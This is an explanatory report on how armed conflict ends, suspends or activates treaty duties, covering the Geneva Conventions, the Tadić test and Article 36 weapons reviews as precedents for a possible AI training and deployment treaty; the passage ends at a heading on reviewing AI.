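# Treaty duties that begin or tighten in armed conflict, and whether an AI treaty could use them

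## How war can end, suspend, continue or start a treaty duty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States write most treaties for peacetime matters such as trade, aviation, fishing and extradition. A smaller number contain wartime duties, which begin or become stricter because an armed conflict exists. An armed conflict is fighting between states, or sustained fighting that involves organised armed groups, whether or not anyone has declared war.

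The best-known wartime duties are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. Other treaties set special wartime rules for museums, tear gas and a Turkish strait. These precedents matter for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) because war is when a government has most reason to break a limit on a militarily useful technology. Training is the computation that produces an AI system by adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A training limit caps the FLOP used to create or further train a system. A deployment limit governs what people may use the finished system for, who may use it and under what supervision.

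A state is a party to a treaty once it has consented to be bound by it, normally through ratification, and the treaty has entered into force for that state. Signing alone is usually not enough, and a treaty creates no duties for a state that never joined. A state that is a party to a conflict, rather than to a treaty, is called a belligerent.

War can terminate a treaty, which ends its duties permanently, or suspend it, so that the duties stop applying during the fighting and may resume afterwards. It can also leave the treaty unaffected, or activate duties that were already in the treaty but did not yet apply. Withdrawal differs because it requires one state's decision to leave.

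### From automatic ending to case-by-case survival

Well into the nineteenth century, the traditional view was that war ended every treaty between the states that fought it. An English admiralty court said in 1817 that "treaties are perishable things and their obligations are dissipated by the first hostility". The International Law Commission quotes this line in its *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties, with commentaries* (2011), the fullest modern treatment of the subject. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law and proposes improvements to it. Zrilič (2022), in *Armed Conflicts and the Law of Treaties*, traces how the traditional view lost ground.

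Under the old rule that war ended treaties, a treaty meant for wartime, such as an agreement on prisoners of war, would expire when war began and never protect anybody. Prussia and the United States addressed this problem as early as 1785 by stating in their Treaty of Friendship and Commerce that armed conflict had no effect on its humanitarian provisions.

American courts then widened the exception. In 1823 the US Supreme Court held that treaties which create permanent rights, and which deal with war as well as peace, are at most suspended while a war lasts. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929) the Court listed the obligations that lawyers generally agreed remain in force, starting with "stipulations in respect of what shall be done in a state of war". By contrast, war annulled treaties of friendship and alliance.

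Courts have held that the War of 1812 ended one clause of the Jay Treaty of 1794, between Britain and the United States, but not another. Article III gave each country's subjects free access to the other's territory, and the court in *Karnuth* held that the war had abrogated it. Article IX let them keep land they already held there. An English judge ruled in 1830 that the two governments had meant this right to be permanent, whether or not they stayed at peace.

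Some lawyers explained such results by what the parties had intended. Others, following the American judge Benjamin Cardozo in *Techt v. Hughes*, asked whether a provision was compatible with the policy or safety of a nation at war. Zrilič finds both tests in the Commission's articles.

Government practice fairly consistently supports the view that treaties about warfare itself stay in force during war. British prize courts, which rule on captured ships, relied on the Declaration of Paris of 1856 and the Hague Conventions during the First World War, and the peace treaties did not specifically revive those agreements. When a foreign government asked in 1923 whether the Red Cross Convention of 1906 was still in force between the former enemies, Britain replied that the war had not affected it. The evidence for other treaties is patchier, and much of it consists of American and European judgments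 about land, inheritance and residence. The International Law Commission acknowledges that relevant state practice is unusually hard to identify.

### The Helsinki resolution of 1985

The Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law), an association of scholars, put the newer view into articles before any official body did. In Helsinki, it adopted *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985), which has eleven short articles. Under Article 2, the outbreak of an armed conflict does not by itself terminate or suspend the treaties in force between the states fighting it.

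Article 3 matters most for wartime duties. Under it, the outbreak of an armed conflict "renders operative", between their parties, treaties that expressly provide for their operation during armed conflict and treaties that must be regarded as operative then because of their nature or purpose. Article 2 covers only whether an existing duty survives the start of fighting, whereas under Article 3 the start of fighting brings the duty into operation. These treaties become operative "in accordance with their own provisions", so drafters can specify which event triggers a duty and how long it lasts. They can instead rely on the treaty's nature or purpose, but that invites an argument about purpose in the middle of a war.

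Under Article 4, a conflict does not entitle a party to unilaterally suspend provisions that protect the human person, unless the treaty allows it.

The resolution binds no state, and its definition of armed conflict covers only international conflicts. Its influence came through the Commission, which based its own general principle on the resolution's Article 2.

### The articles of 2011

The first step in the International Law Commission's approach is Article 3, under which an armed conflict does not *ipso facto* (by that fact alone) terminate or suspend a treaty, whether between belligerents or between a belligerent and a state outside the conflict. Zrilič describes this as a presumption that treaties survive, but the Commission considered a presumption of continuity and rejected it, partly from concern that existing law might not support one.

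Under Article 4, if a treaty contains provisions on how it operates in armed conflict, those provisions apply. If it contains none, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation apply under Article 5. If those rules do not settle the matter, Article 6 lists factors to weigh. These include the treaty's subject matter, object and purpose, content and number of parties, as well as the conflict's territorial extent, scale, intensity and duration and, in a civil war, the degree of outside involvement. *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, by Lucius Caflisch, the Commission's rapporteur in the last stage of the work, gives the example of air transport agreements, which may well continue to operate in areas away from the hostilities.

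Article 7 refers to an annex of twelve types of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, in whole or in part, during armed conflict:

- the law of armed conflict, including international humanitarian law, which limits how belligerents fight and protects people who take no part or no longer take part in the fighting;
- permanent regimes and boundaries;
- multilateral law-making treaties;
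- international criminal justice;
- friendship, commerce and navigation, and private rights;
- human rights;
- the environment;
- international watercourses;
- aquifers;
- the founding treaties of international organisations;
- the peaceful settlement of disputes;
- diplomatic and consular relations.

Being on the list creates a presumption that a state can rebut. Arms control is not on the list. Zrilič reports that scholars and national courts commonly class disarmament agreements, along with treaties of friendship and non-aggression, among the "political" treaties that war ends. A treaty that capped AI training and was silent on war would look much like a disarmament agreement. Its defenders could call it a multilateral law-making treaty, but the Commission admits that this term may be hard to define clearly. It would be safer to state in the treaty what happens to it in war, which the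 Commission calls "a practice worth encouraging".

Vague drafting can leave a treaty duty open to suspension in war. In 2005 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission considered a 1993 protocol under which Ethiopia owed pensions to former employees who had become Eritreans. It held that the war between the two countries had suspended the protocol, in part because the text did not plainly show an intention to keep it in force during hostilities.

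The tribunal in *Guris v. Syria* (2020) reached the opposite result. A Turkish company that had lost cement works in the Syrian war claimed under an investment treaty between Turkey and Syria, and Syria argued that the fighting had suspended the treaty. The arbitrators disagreed because Syria had given no notice of suspension. They also inferred that the treaty was meant to apply in wartime, since it contained a clause on war losses and a promise to protect investments. Zrilič objects that such provisions prove only that they themselves apply in war, because Article 11 of the Commission's articles allows some parts of a treaty to lapse while others continue. The objection seems right, so a drafter who wants a particular duty to hold in wartime should attach the wartime clause to that duty.

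The *Guris* tribunal was the first international tribunal to apply the 2011 articles, and it treated several of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. That reading was generous, because the articles are not binding and governments agreed in 2017 that it was too early to turn them into a convention. Some governments wanted civil wars taken out of the definition of armed conflict, and others criticized the annex as too broad.

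The Commission did not keep the Institute's "renders operative" article as a separate rule, but its own Article 4 is broad enough to cover a clause that starts a duty. Its commentary applies the same idea to neutrality, the legal status of a state that stays out of others' wars. Neutrality under a treaty "becomes fully operational only at the outbreak of an armed conflict" between other states.

### Clauses that loosen duties in an emergency

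Peacetime treaties that address war often release states from their duties. Article 89 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on civil aviation, says that in case of war the Convention "shall not affect the freedom of action" of the states affected, whether they are belligerents or neutrals. A state that declares a national emergency gains the same freedom once it notifies the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. Zhang (2023) explains in *Protection of aviation security through the establishment of prohibited airspace* that this allows a state at war to close its airspace to aircraft of one nationality, which the Convention forbids in peacetime.

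The 1944 Chicago Convention does not define "war", and states have disagreed about its meaning since. In February 1971, after a hijacking, India barred Pakistani civil aircraft, and only those, from flying over its territory. When Pakistan complained to the ICAO Council, India relied on Article 89, arguing that "war" covered the period after the fighting of 1965 and even military tension short of war. The Council rejected India's objection without recording reasons, and on appeal the International Court of Justice did not decide what the word meant.

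The question came up again after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. On 12 May 2025, the ICAO Council voted that Russia had breached the Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. According to ICAO, this was the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between states. The Council accepted in its written reasons that military operations which comply with humanitarian law do not violate that rule (quoted in Pezzano 2026, *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*). Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, arguing much more broadly that the Convention does not apply at all to what states do in armed conflict. If the Court agreed, airliners near a war would lose most of the treaty's protection because of one undefined word.

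Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 human rights treaty, gives states a narrower release from their duties. A government may depart from the Covenant only in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only after officially proclaiming it. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, must respect the state's other international obligations and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Even then, the government may not depart from certain rights, including the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, adds that the measures must be exceptional and temporary. War does not automatically qualify as such an emergency. While the Committee was drafting its guidance, two members wanted it to state clearly that armed conflict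 alone does not justify a departure.

### Duties that run the other way

The interwar naval treaties also let a state at war suspend their limits, so this kind of release exists outside aviation and human rights law. Wartime duties instead begin or tighten in armed conflict, and they follow four patterns.

Some duties begin in war. The Third Geneva Convention requires a state to treat captured enemy soldiers humanely, which applies only once there is a conflict and someone has been captured. Other duties tighten in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas against rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare. A state cannot give up some duties while it is fighting. If a state at war announces its withdrawal from the Geneva Conventions, it remains bound by them at least until peace returns. This report calls such a rule a wartime withdrawal bar. Some peacetime duties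 also prepare for war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, for example, requires a state to review whether it could lawfully use a new weapon before it has occasion to use it.

One treaty can combine several patterns. Under Article 18, the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property applies in armed conflict "apart from the provisions which shall take effect in time of peace".

The disputes over Article 89 suggest what to ask about any duty of this sort:

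1. What is the trigger, the fact or decision that brings the duty into operation? "War" proved a poor one.
2. Who decides that the trigger has occurred? India decided for itself in 1971, and the ICAO Council overruled its objection.
3. What must the state then do, or stop doing?
4. What exceptions exist? The usual candidate is military necessity, the argument that a measure is needed to defeat the enemy, which excuses a departure only where the rule itself allows for it.
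5. How can a state leave? Many arms control treaties contain a supreme-interests clause, under which a state may go, after notice, when extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. War is an obvious candidate for such an event.
6. Who enforces the duty, and how soon? In the case of MH17, the Council's finding came nearly eleven years after the missile.

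## The Geneva Conventions: duties that begin with the first hostilities

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply as soon as there is an armed conflict, a different trigger from the "war" that the Chicago Convention had left undefined five years earlier. Whether there is an armed conflict depends on what the forces on the ground are doing, so a government cannot stop the duties from beginning by denying that it is at war.

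The drafters chose the term "armed conflict" deliberately. A 1952 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have tasked with promoting this law, explains that a state that commits a hostile act can always pretend that it is carrying out a police action or defending itself, and that the term makes such arguments harder. The ICRC opinion paper *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) repeats the point and sets out how the organisation's lawyers classify fighting today.

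### Common Articles 2 and 3

The four Conventions share several articles word for word. One of these, Common Article 2, deals with conflicts between states. McLaughlin (2016), in *Common Article 2 as a paradigmatically challenging threshold*, calls its wording "deceptively simple". The article covers declared war and "any other armed conflict" between two or more parties to the Conventions, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war. It also covers the occupation of all or part of a party's territory, even if nobody resists. Every state has now ratified the Conventions, so in practice the article applies whenever any two states fight.

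Under the 1949 wording, a declaration of war is still enough by itself to bring the Conventions into operation, even if no one has fired a shot. Dinstein recalls in *The Initiation, Suspension, and Termination of War* that several Latin American countries declared war on Germany in the Second World War without any active hostilities following. Applying the Conventions in such a case would matter to enemy citizens whom the government might intern.

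Declarations of war are a poor trigger for treaty duties because states seldom issue them. A Hague Convention of 1907 required a declaration or an ultimatum before hostilities, but Dinstein finds that practice hardly changed afterwards. Governments want to avoid triggering the law of neutrality, and since aggressive war became illegal they have also avoided the word "war". Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a declaration. In 1958 an American federal court held that President Nasser of Egypt had declared war on Britain and France in a 1956 speech to a Cairo crowd. In 1976 an arbitrator decided that the president of Pakistan had not declared war on India in 1965, although he had said in a broadcast that the two countries were "at war". According to the International Law Association's 2010 report on armed conflict, declarations no longer determined after 1945 whether a war legally existed.

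Common Article 3 covers armed conflict "not of an international character", in which a government fights an armed group or armed groups fight each other. It is much shorter than the law for conflicts between states. It requires humane treatment for people who take no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or fallen ill. It bans murder, torture, hostage-taking, degrading treatment, and punishment without a proper trial, and requires care for the wounded and sick. Unusually for a treaty between states, it binds armed groups as well as governments.

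### The Tadić test

Neither article defines armed conflict. The definition courts now use came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations Security Council set up in 1993. Its prosecutors charged Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, with crimes against civilians in the Prijedor region of Bosnia in 1992. He argued on appeal that no armed conflict had existed there at the time.

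On 2 October 1995 the appeals chamber held that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". Within a state, one exists when there is protracted armed violence between the authorities and organised armed groups, or between such groups. The chamber also ruled that humanitarian law applies throughout the territory of warring states and, in an internal conflict, throughout the territory a party controls, even where there is no fighting. Tadić's argument therefore failed whether or not there was fighting in Prijedor.

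Classifying a situation starts with who is fighting whom. If two states are on opposite sides, any hostile use of force between them is enough to make it an international armed conflict. The same applies if a state acts through an armed group under its "overall control", meaning that it equips and finances the group and also helps plan its military activity. A government that invites foreign troops to fight rebels on its territory is not in conflict with the state that sends them, as long as they stay within the limits of its consent.

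If one side is an independent armed group, the group must also be organised and the violence must be intense, two conditions that later judgments drew from the *Tadić* wording. Signs of organisation include a command structure, disciplinary rules, a headquarters, a supply of weapons and recruits, and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire as a single party. Courts judge intensity by the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who flee. They weigh these signs together and don't require any one of them. Organisation matters because a group can keep the rules only if its leaders can make its members obey.

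It is less clear when humanitarian law stops applying. The *Tadić* judges held that it continues until "a general conclusion of peace" or, in an internal conflict, a peaceful settlement. Formal peace can come long after the fighting ends. The Soviet Union and Japan, for example, ended their state of war only in 1956. For conflicts between states, the ICRC therefore treats the general close of military operations as the end point, which includes an end to troop movements that prepare for more fighting. An unstable ceasefire does not meet that standard. Some duties last longer. Prisoners of war keep their protection until their captor has released them and sent them home, even if the conflict ended years before.

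### Calling a war an operation

Russia called its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 a "special military operation", but it still had duties to Ukrainian prisoners under the Geneva Conventions, because the use of force triggers those duties. They apply regardless of who started the fighting or who had the better reason. A separate body of law, based mainly on the UN Charter, governs whether a state may use force at all. The ICRC insists on keeping the two apart so that victims on both sides have the same protection.

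The duties begin when certain facts exist, but somebody still has to establish those facts, and no central authority does so. Each belligerent has to classify its own situation. The ICRC makes a separate assessment, which it generally gives to the parties and publishes, but nobody has to accept it. A court may rule, but usually long afterwards; the *Tadić* decision came three years after the alleged crimes. Denying that a conflict exists therefore does not remove the duties, but it can delay compliance. A treaty with more burdensome duties would give governments more reason to deny the facts.

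### Three test cases

If soldiers from two states exchange fire across a border for ten minutes and one side captures a wounded man from the other, the ICRC considers this an armed conflict and the man a prisoner of war. The length of the fighting and the number of dead do not matter, and an attack counts even if the other side never fires back. Mistakes and unauthorized acts by individuals are exceptions. A state also does not start an armed conflict when its coast guard meets resistance while boarding a foreign fishing boat, or when it only sells or gives weapons to a belligerent.

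Governments do not always act as if this were the law. They often call such clashes incidents, and the International Law Association's committee concluded from state practice that every armed conflict, including one between states, involves fighting of some intensity. The ICRC has the better argument about captives, who need protection from the first minute and whose captors can easily provide it. Its argument is weaker for rules that loosen restraints, such as the rule that soldiers in an armed conflict may shoot enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat. There is good reason not to want a skirmish to trigger that permission.

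Cyber operations are harder to classify. Experts generally accept that an operation with physical effects like a bomb's, such as destroying generators, starts an armed conflict between the states involved. The law is unsettled when an operation only disrupts or disables digital systems, for example by shutting down a payment network for a week without damaging equipment. Counting loss of function as force could turn much of the hostile activity that governments now treat as espionage or crime into armed conflict, but excluding it would allow a state to paralyse another's economy without triggering any wartime duties. Attribution adds a difficulty, because private hackers who are not acting for a state cannot start an armed conflict between states.

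In a civil war, the disagreement is usually over the facts. Riots and banditry fall below the threshold, and a single attack by an armed group will almost never reach it. As the violence grows, the government has reasons to deny that the threshold has been reached. According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, states prefer to speak of police actions against criminals because they do not want to admit that they have lost control or give the group the standing of an enemy army. Common Article 3 addresses the second concern by stating that its application does not affect the legal status of the parties.

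When rebel groups form a loose alliance, each group's attacks may be too few to reach the threshold even though their combined attacks would pass it. The ICRC's updated commentary of 2025 clarifies that a shared ideology is not enough to show that such groups are coordinating, as Fortin (2026) points out in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*. Additional Protocol II of 1977, which adds protections in civil wars, has a higher threshold. It applies only if the rebels control enough territory to sustain military operations and carry out the Protocol, so a government can have duties under common Article 3 but not under the Protocol.

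Bosnia shows that the categories of international and internal conflict can overlap. In November 1991 Yugoslavia and Croatia made an agreement on humanitarian rules that did not mention common Article 3, which suggests that they saw their war as international. In May 1992 the factions inside Bosnia based their own agreement on common Article 3, but added rules that normally apply only between states. The *Tadić* judges concluded that the fighting had both international and internal aspects. The classification mattered because lawyers generally understood that "grave breaches", the worst violations of the Conventions, could occur only in conflicts between states.

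### What begins and what already binds

Once a conflict between states exists, the main rules on how to fight come into operation. The Conventions mostly protect people whom the enemy has in its power. Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains the detailed rules on attacks. The United States and some other military powers have not joined it, but its core rules also bind them as customary law. Four duties matter most for what follows:

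- Distinction: forces must direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: a commander may not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions: those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target proves to be civilian.
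- Treatment of prisoners: a captor must treat prisoners of war humanely, may not torture them for information, and must send them home without delay once active hostilities end.

Other duties apply in peacetime, and Common Article 2 refers to them as "the provisions which shall be implemented in peacetime". States must teach the Conventions to their armed forces, spread knowledge of them among the public, and pass criminal laws that punish grave breaches such as wilful killing and torture. They must also search for people suspected of grave breaches and either try them or hand them over to a state that will. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. The ICRC also counts the bans on stockpiling chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which apply in peace and war, as part of international humanitarian law.

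The peacetime duties make the wartime ones workable. A soldier who first hears of the rules when he takes a prisoner is unlikely to follow them, and a country without a suitable criminal law may be unable to try him for breaking them.

### Necessity and the enemy's violations

Commanders have often pleaded military necessity to excuse a breach. As the ICRC points out, the drafters already weighed what armies need against the aim of making war less cruel, so a commander who pleads necessity against a rule is asking for it to be counted twice. An American tribunal at Nuremberg rejected such a plea in 1948 when it tried German generals for killing hostages.

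The drafters wrote the exceptions they wanted into the rules themselves. An occupying army may not destroy private property unless military operations make the destruction "absolutely necessary". It may evacuate an area for imperative military reasons, but must bring the people back once fighting there has ceased. A state may keep ICRC delegates away from the prisoners of war it holds only for reasons of imperative military necessity, and only as an exceptional and temporary measure. Proportionality works differently, because the rule itself requires a commander to weigh military advantage against expected civilian harm. The bans on torturing prisoners, taking hostages and attacking civilians have no exceptions.

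The Hague Conventions of 1907 had a *si omnes* ("if all") clause, which made the rules apply only if every belligerent was a party. If one small state that had not ratified entered the war, it could release everyone else from the rules. Belligerents also claimed a right of reprisal, which meant retaliating by deliberately breaking a rule to make an enemy return to it. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* describes how states removed such open forms of reciprocity when they revised the Geneva Conventions after the Second World War.

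Reprisals could lead to the execution of prisoners. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) describes how Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen on 15 August 1945, just after hearing the emperor announce the surrender. American bombers had burned down 22 per cent of the city's buildings that June. The officers acted under a 1942 Japanese law that treated air raids on Japan as violations of international law, punishable by death. Colonel Yoshinao Sato, who led the group, later testified that the law was meant to deter further raids and start an anti-war movement among American mothers. A military commission convicted him and 24 others.

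The Conventions of 1949 forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and civilians in enemy hands, and common Article 1 requires states to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances". A state may normally suspend a treaty if another party seriously violates it, but Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not allow this for provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties. Suspending them would harm prisoners and others who did not commit the violation. A state that withdraws from the Conventions during a war stays bound by them while the war lasts.

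States have not given up reprisals altogether. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures the Protocol otherwise forbids, in order to make the enemy stop.

### Evidence on compliance

Political scientists have used statistics to test whether these duties restrain armies, and the two best-known studies seem to disagree.

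Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, estimated how many civilians each side intentionally killed in every interstate war from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that states that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. The result was the same for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined, and when the researchers left out the world wars or all cases of occupation. States killed significantly more civilians when they fought wars of attrition or fought guerrillas, when they had expansive aims, and when the war was long. These findings suggest that governments attack civilians when they think it will help them win.

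*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification had no effect on the behaviour of other states. Reciprocity was stronger when both enemies had ratified. The data came from *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006), which covers twentieth-century interstate wars. Each entry rates one state's conduct towards one enemy in one war on one of nine issues, among them prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons, so American conduct towards Japan is a separate entry from Japanese conduct towards the United States.

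Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Valentino and colleagues counted civilian deaths, while Morrow examined nine issues, including the treatment of civilians, where the treaties have been among the least successful. In his 2009 manuscript he writes that states have generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, that limits on targeting civilians have generally failed, and that the rules on prisoners have worked in some wars and failed in others. Both findings can be true if treaties restrain some kinds of conduct but do little for civilians. The test on civilians was also a hard one for the treaties to pass, because many of the states in the data had promised rather little about bombing cities. No Geneva Convention dealt mainly with civilians before 1949, and the detailed rules on attacks date only from 1977.

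Morrow explains the pattern by pointing out that no higher authority can punish a state already at war, so a rule survives only if each side expects the other to keep it and does better by keeping it too. Ratification is a public way to create that expectation. Compliance is lower where individual soldiers have more scope to break the rule on their own. Thousands of infantrymen can each decide to shoot a man who is surrendering, whereas a gas attack needs special munitions and orders from above. A government that wants to prevent a gas attack therefore usually can, and its enemy can be fairly sure who is responsible if one happens. By the same reasoning, states would be more likely to keep wartime limits on decisions that a few senior people control.

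Reciprocity can also lead to more violations. *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book on wars from 1899 to 1991, reports that joint ratification made restraint more likely but also made retaliatory violations more likely once restraint had failed. So although the Conventions forbid reprisals against prisoners and civilians, states seem to have followed the rules partly because they feared retaliation.

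The book compares death rates among prisoners held in German camps in the Second World War. About 100,000 prisoners from the Western powers died, or 4 per cent, compared with more than 3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's theory. But the Nazi leadership also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned the eastern campaign as a war of annihilation, so nobody can tell from this comparison alone how many Soviet prisoners died because the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaties.

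The finding on democracies is open to a similar doubt. Those that ratify may be the ones that already intended to behave well, in which case ratification reveals their intentions without changing them. Democracies also do not do well on every measure. *Restraint or Propellant?*, an article on interstate wars between 1900 and 2003, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants.

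Chilton points out two limits on applying such results today. Both datasets cover only wars between states, while most wars are now fought inside them. And every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification reveals little about what any particular enemy will do. That leaves day-to-day conduct as the main evidence a belligerent has about its enemy's intentions. *Protection of Civilians in Crisis*, written by the Peace Research Institute Oslo for the Conventions' 75th anniversary, warns that repeated, unpunished war crimes are gradually undermining states' trust in each other's compliance. The institute doubts that naming and shaming violators can restore that trust, and recommends diplomacy that keeps the law in line with states' own interests.

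## Article 36 weapons reviews: a peacetime duty aimed at war

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the Protocol's parties in peace and in war, from the moment a state starts to study a new weapon until its forces adopt it. The duty is connected with war because the state must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances", and reviewers judge this by how the armed forces expect to use it in an armed conflict.

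A step in the state's own procurement triggers the review. Nobody has to establish that an armed conflict exists, so Article 36 avoids the disputes over classification that can delay compliance with the Geneva Conventions. But the state that wants the weapon also decides whether it needs a review, carries out the review and usually keeps the result secret. Some governments negotiating the Protocol proposed an international body to review weapons, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute. The proposal found little support, and each state was left to review its own weapons.

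### What counts as a new weapon

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method of warfare". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) works out a meaning for each from state practice.

A weapon is an instrument that forces can use for an attack, which in humanitarian law means an act of violence against the adversary. Some states also count software that disables a network or deletes data. The term covers whole weapon systems, so a state that reviews a missile must also look at the sensor that guides it. Buchan classes Israel's Iron Dome as a weapon system. It detects incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and launches interceptors in one continuous process.

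A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on what a force can attack. Germany's definition also includes objects that directly influence defence, according to the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of how nine governments conduct reviews. (SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.) A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones, and does not include the tactics of individual soldiers.

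The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, but its Department of Defense told SIPRI that a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often also review any new method suggested for it.

A weapon can be new to a state even if other armies have used it for years. The buyer must do its own review and may not rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. In Buchan's view, a weapon also becomes new when its owner materially changes it. Software that defended a state's own networks needs another review if the state modifies it to attack an enemy's, but a drone does not need one because engineers made it lighter to save fuel. Buchan also wants a new review when the state's legal obligations change, for example when it joins a treaty.

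Reviews should start early and become more thorough as the project advances. A brief check is enough while officials are only exploring an idea. If a state is developing surveillance software for its police, the duty to review it begins once the state decides that the software would be useful in armed conflict.

### Who reviews, and what they can decide

Belgium set up a review commission in 2002. It has six permanent members from the defence ministry, including a military doctor. It advises the Chief of Defence, who usually follows the advice but doesn't have to. In 2015, Germany created a standing group whose legal assessment is binding unless overruled. The Netherlands has had a commission since 1978, and the defence minister's decision on its advice binds the armed forces.

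Article 36 requires none of these bodies. Buchan thinks a single official could do a review, or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, if they have the necessary expertise. W. Hays Parks, the US Army's weapon review authority from 1979 to 2003, concluded from the negotiating history that reviews must take place at the national government level. Ronald Alcala cites him and takes the same view in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023). The disagreement matters most in wartime, when national reviewers may be far from the soldiers who want a weapon reviewed.

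Reviewers first look for a treaty or customary rule that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as treaties do for blinding lasers and chemical weapons. If they find none, they turn to general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on weapons that forces cannot direct at a military target. They must apply all international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law, but only to the weapon's normal or expected use. They need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

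The Dutch commission can recommend approval, approval with conditions or rejection. It has approved very few weapons without conditions, and it sometimes requires a second review after a set period. The conditions go into operating instructions or orders that the whole force must follow. A typical condition might allow troops to fire an incendiary weapon at vehicles and buildings but not at people. Belgium's reviewers have recommended minimum firing distances for non-lethal weapons after seeing tests on models of the human body.

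Article 36 reviews therefore have most of their practical effect through conditions on use, which makes Article 36 a closer precedent for limits on deploying AI than for limits on training it. A reviewer has no reason to consider how much computation was used to train a system unless it helps predict what the system will do.

### Few known reviewers, and little published evidence

By June 2024, 174 states had joined the Protocol, according to the ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). Far fewer seem to carry out Article 36. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, calls its implementation poor. The usual estimate, which dates from 2019 and which Buchan repeats, is that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Nobody appears to have published a newer count, and the true number could be higher because governments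 keep reviews confidential. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano see a positive trend in reviews of cyber weapons but give no figure.

The low number of parties that seem to conduct reviews also weakens the argument that Article 36 reflects customary law. Because so many states have joined the treaty, there is little practice outside it from which custom could grow. Some courts treat very wide membership as evidence of custom in itself, but that is hard to do here when most members don't seem to comply.

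The United States and Israel are the only states outside the Protocol known to conduct reviews, and neither accepts that customary law requires them. American policy has required reviews since 1974, before the Protocol existed, but the government told other states that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but says that Article 36 does not bind it.

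The ICRC argues instead that the duty in common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it, already requires weapons reviews. Buchan agrees in part, because a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it doesn't check a weapon before using it in battle. But a duty based on common Article 1 would cover only humanitarian law and would begin only shortly before use, whereas Article 36 covers all international law and begins when a state first studies a weapon.

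Even when a state reviews its weapons, other governments learn little. Belgium and the Netherlands show their records only to officials who need to see them. The ICRC's commentary and its guidance on Article 36 both say that parties may ask each other about their review procedures. This right to information doesn't extend to the findings on a particular weapon. Fourteen states met in 2015 to compare how they conduct reviews (UK government, 2016), and France has proposed regular exchanges.

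States have good reason to keep these reviews secret, since a review may describe exactly where a weapon fails. But if Morrow is right that wartime restraint depends on each side expecting the other to keep the rules, a confidential review can do little to create that expectation, because the enemy sees how the weapon behaves but never learns whether a lawyer imposed conditions on it.

### Why AI is hard to review

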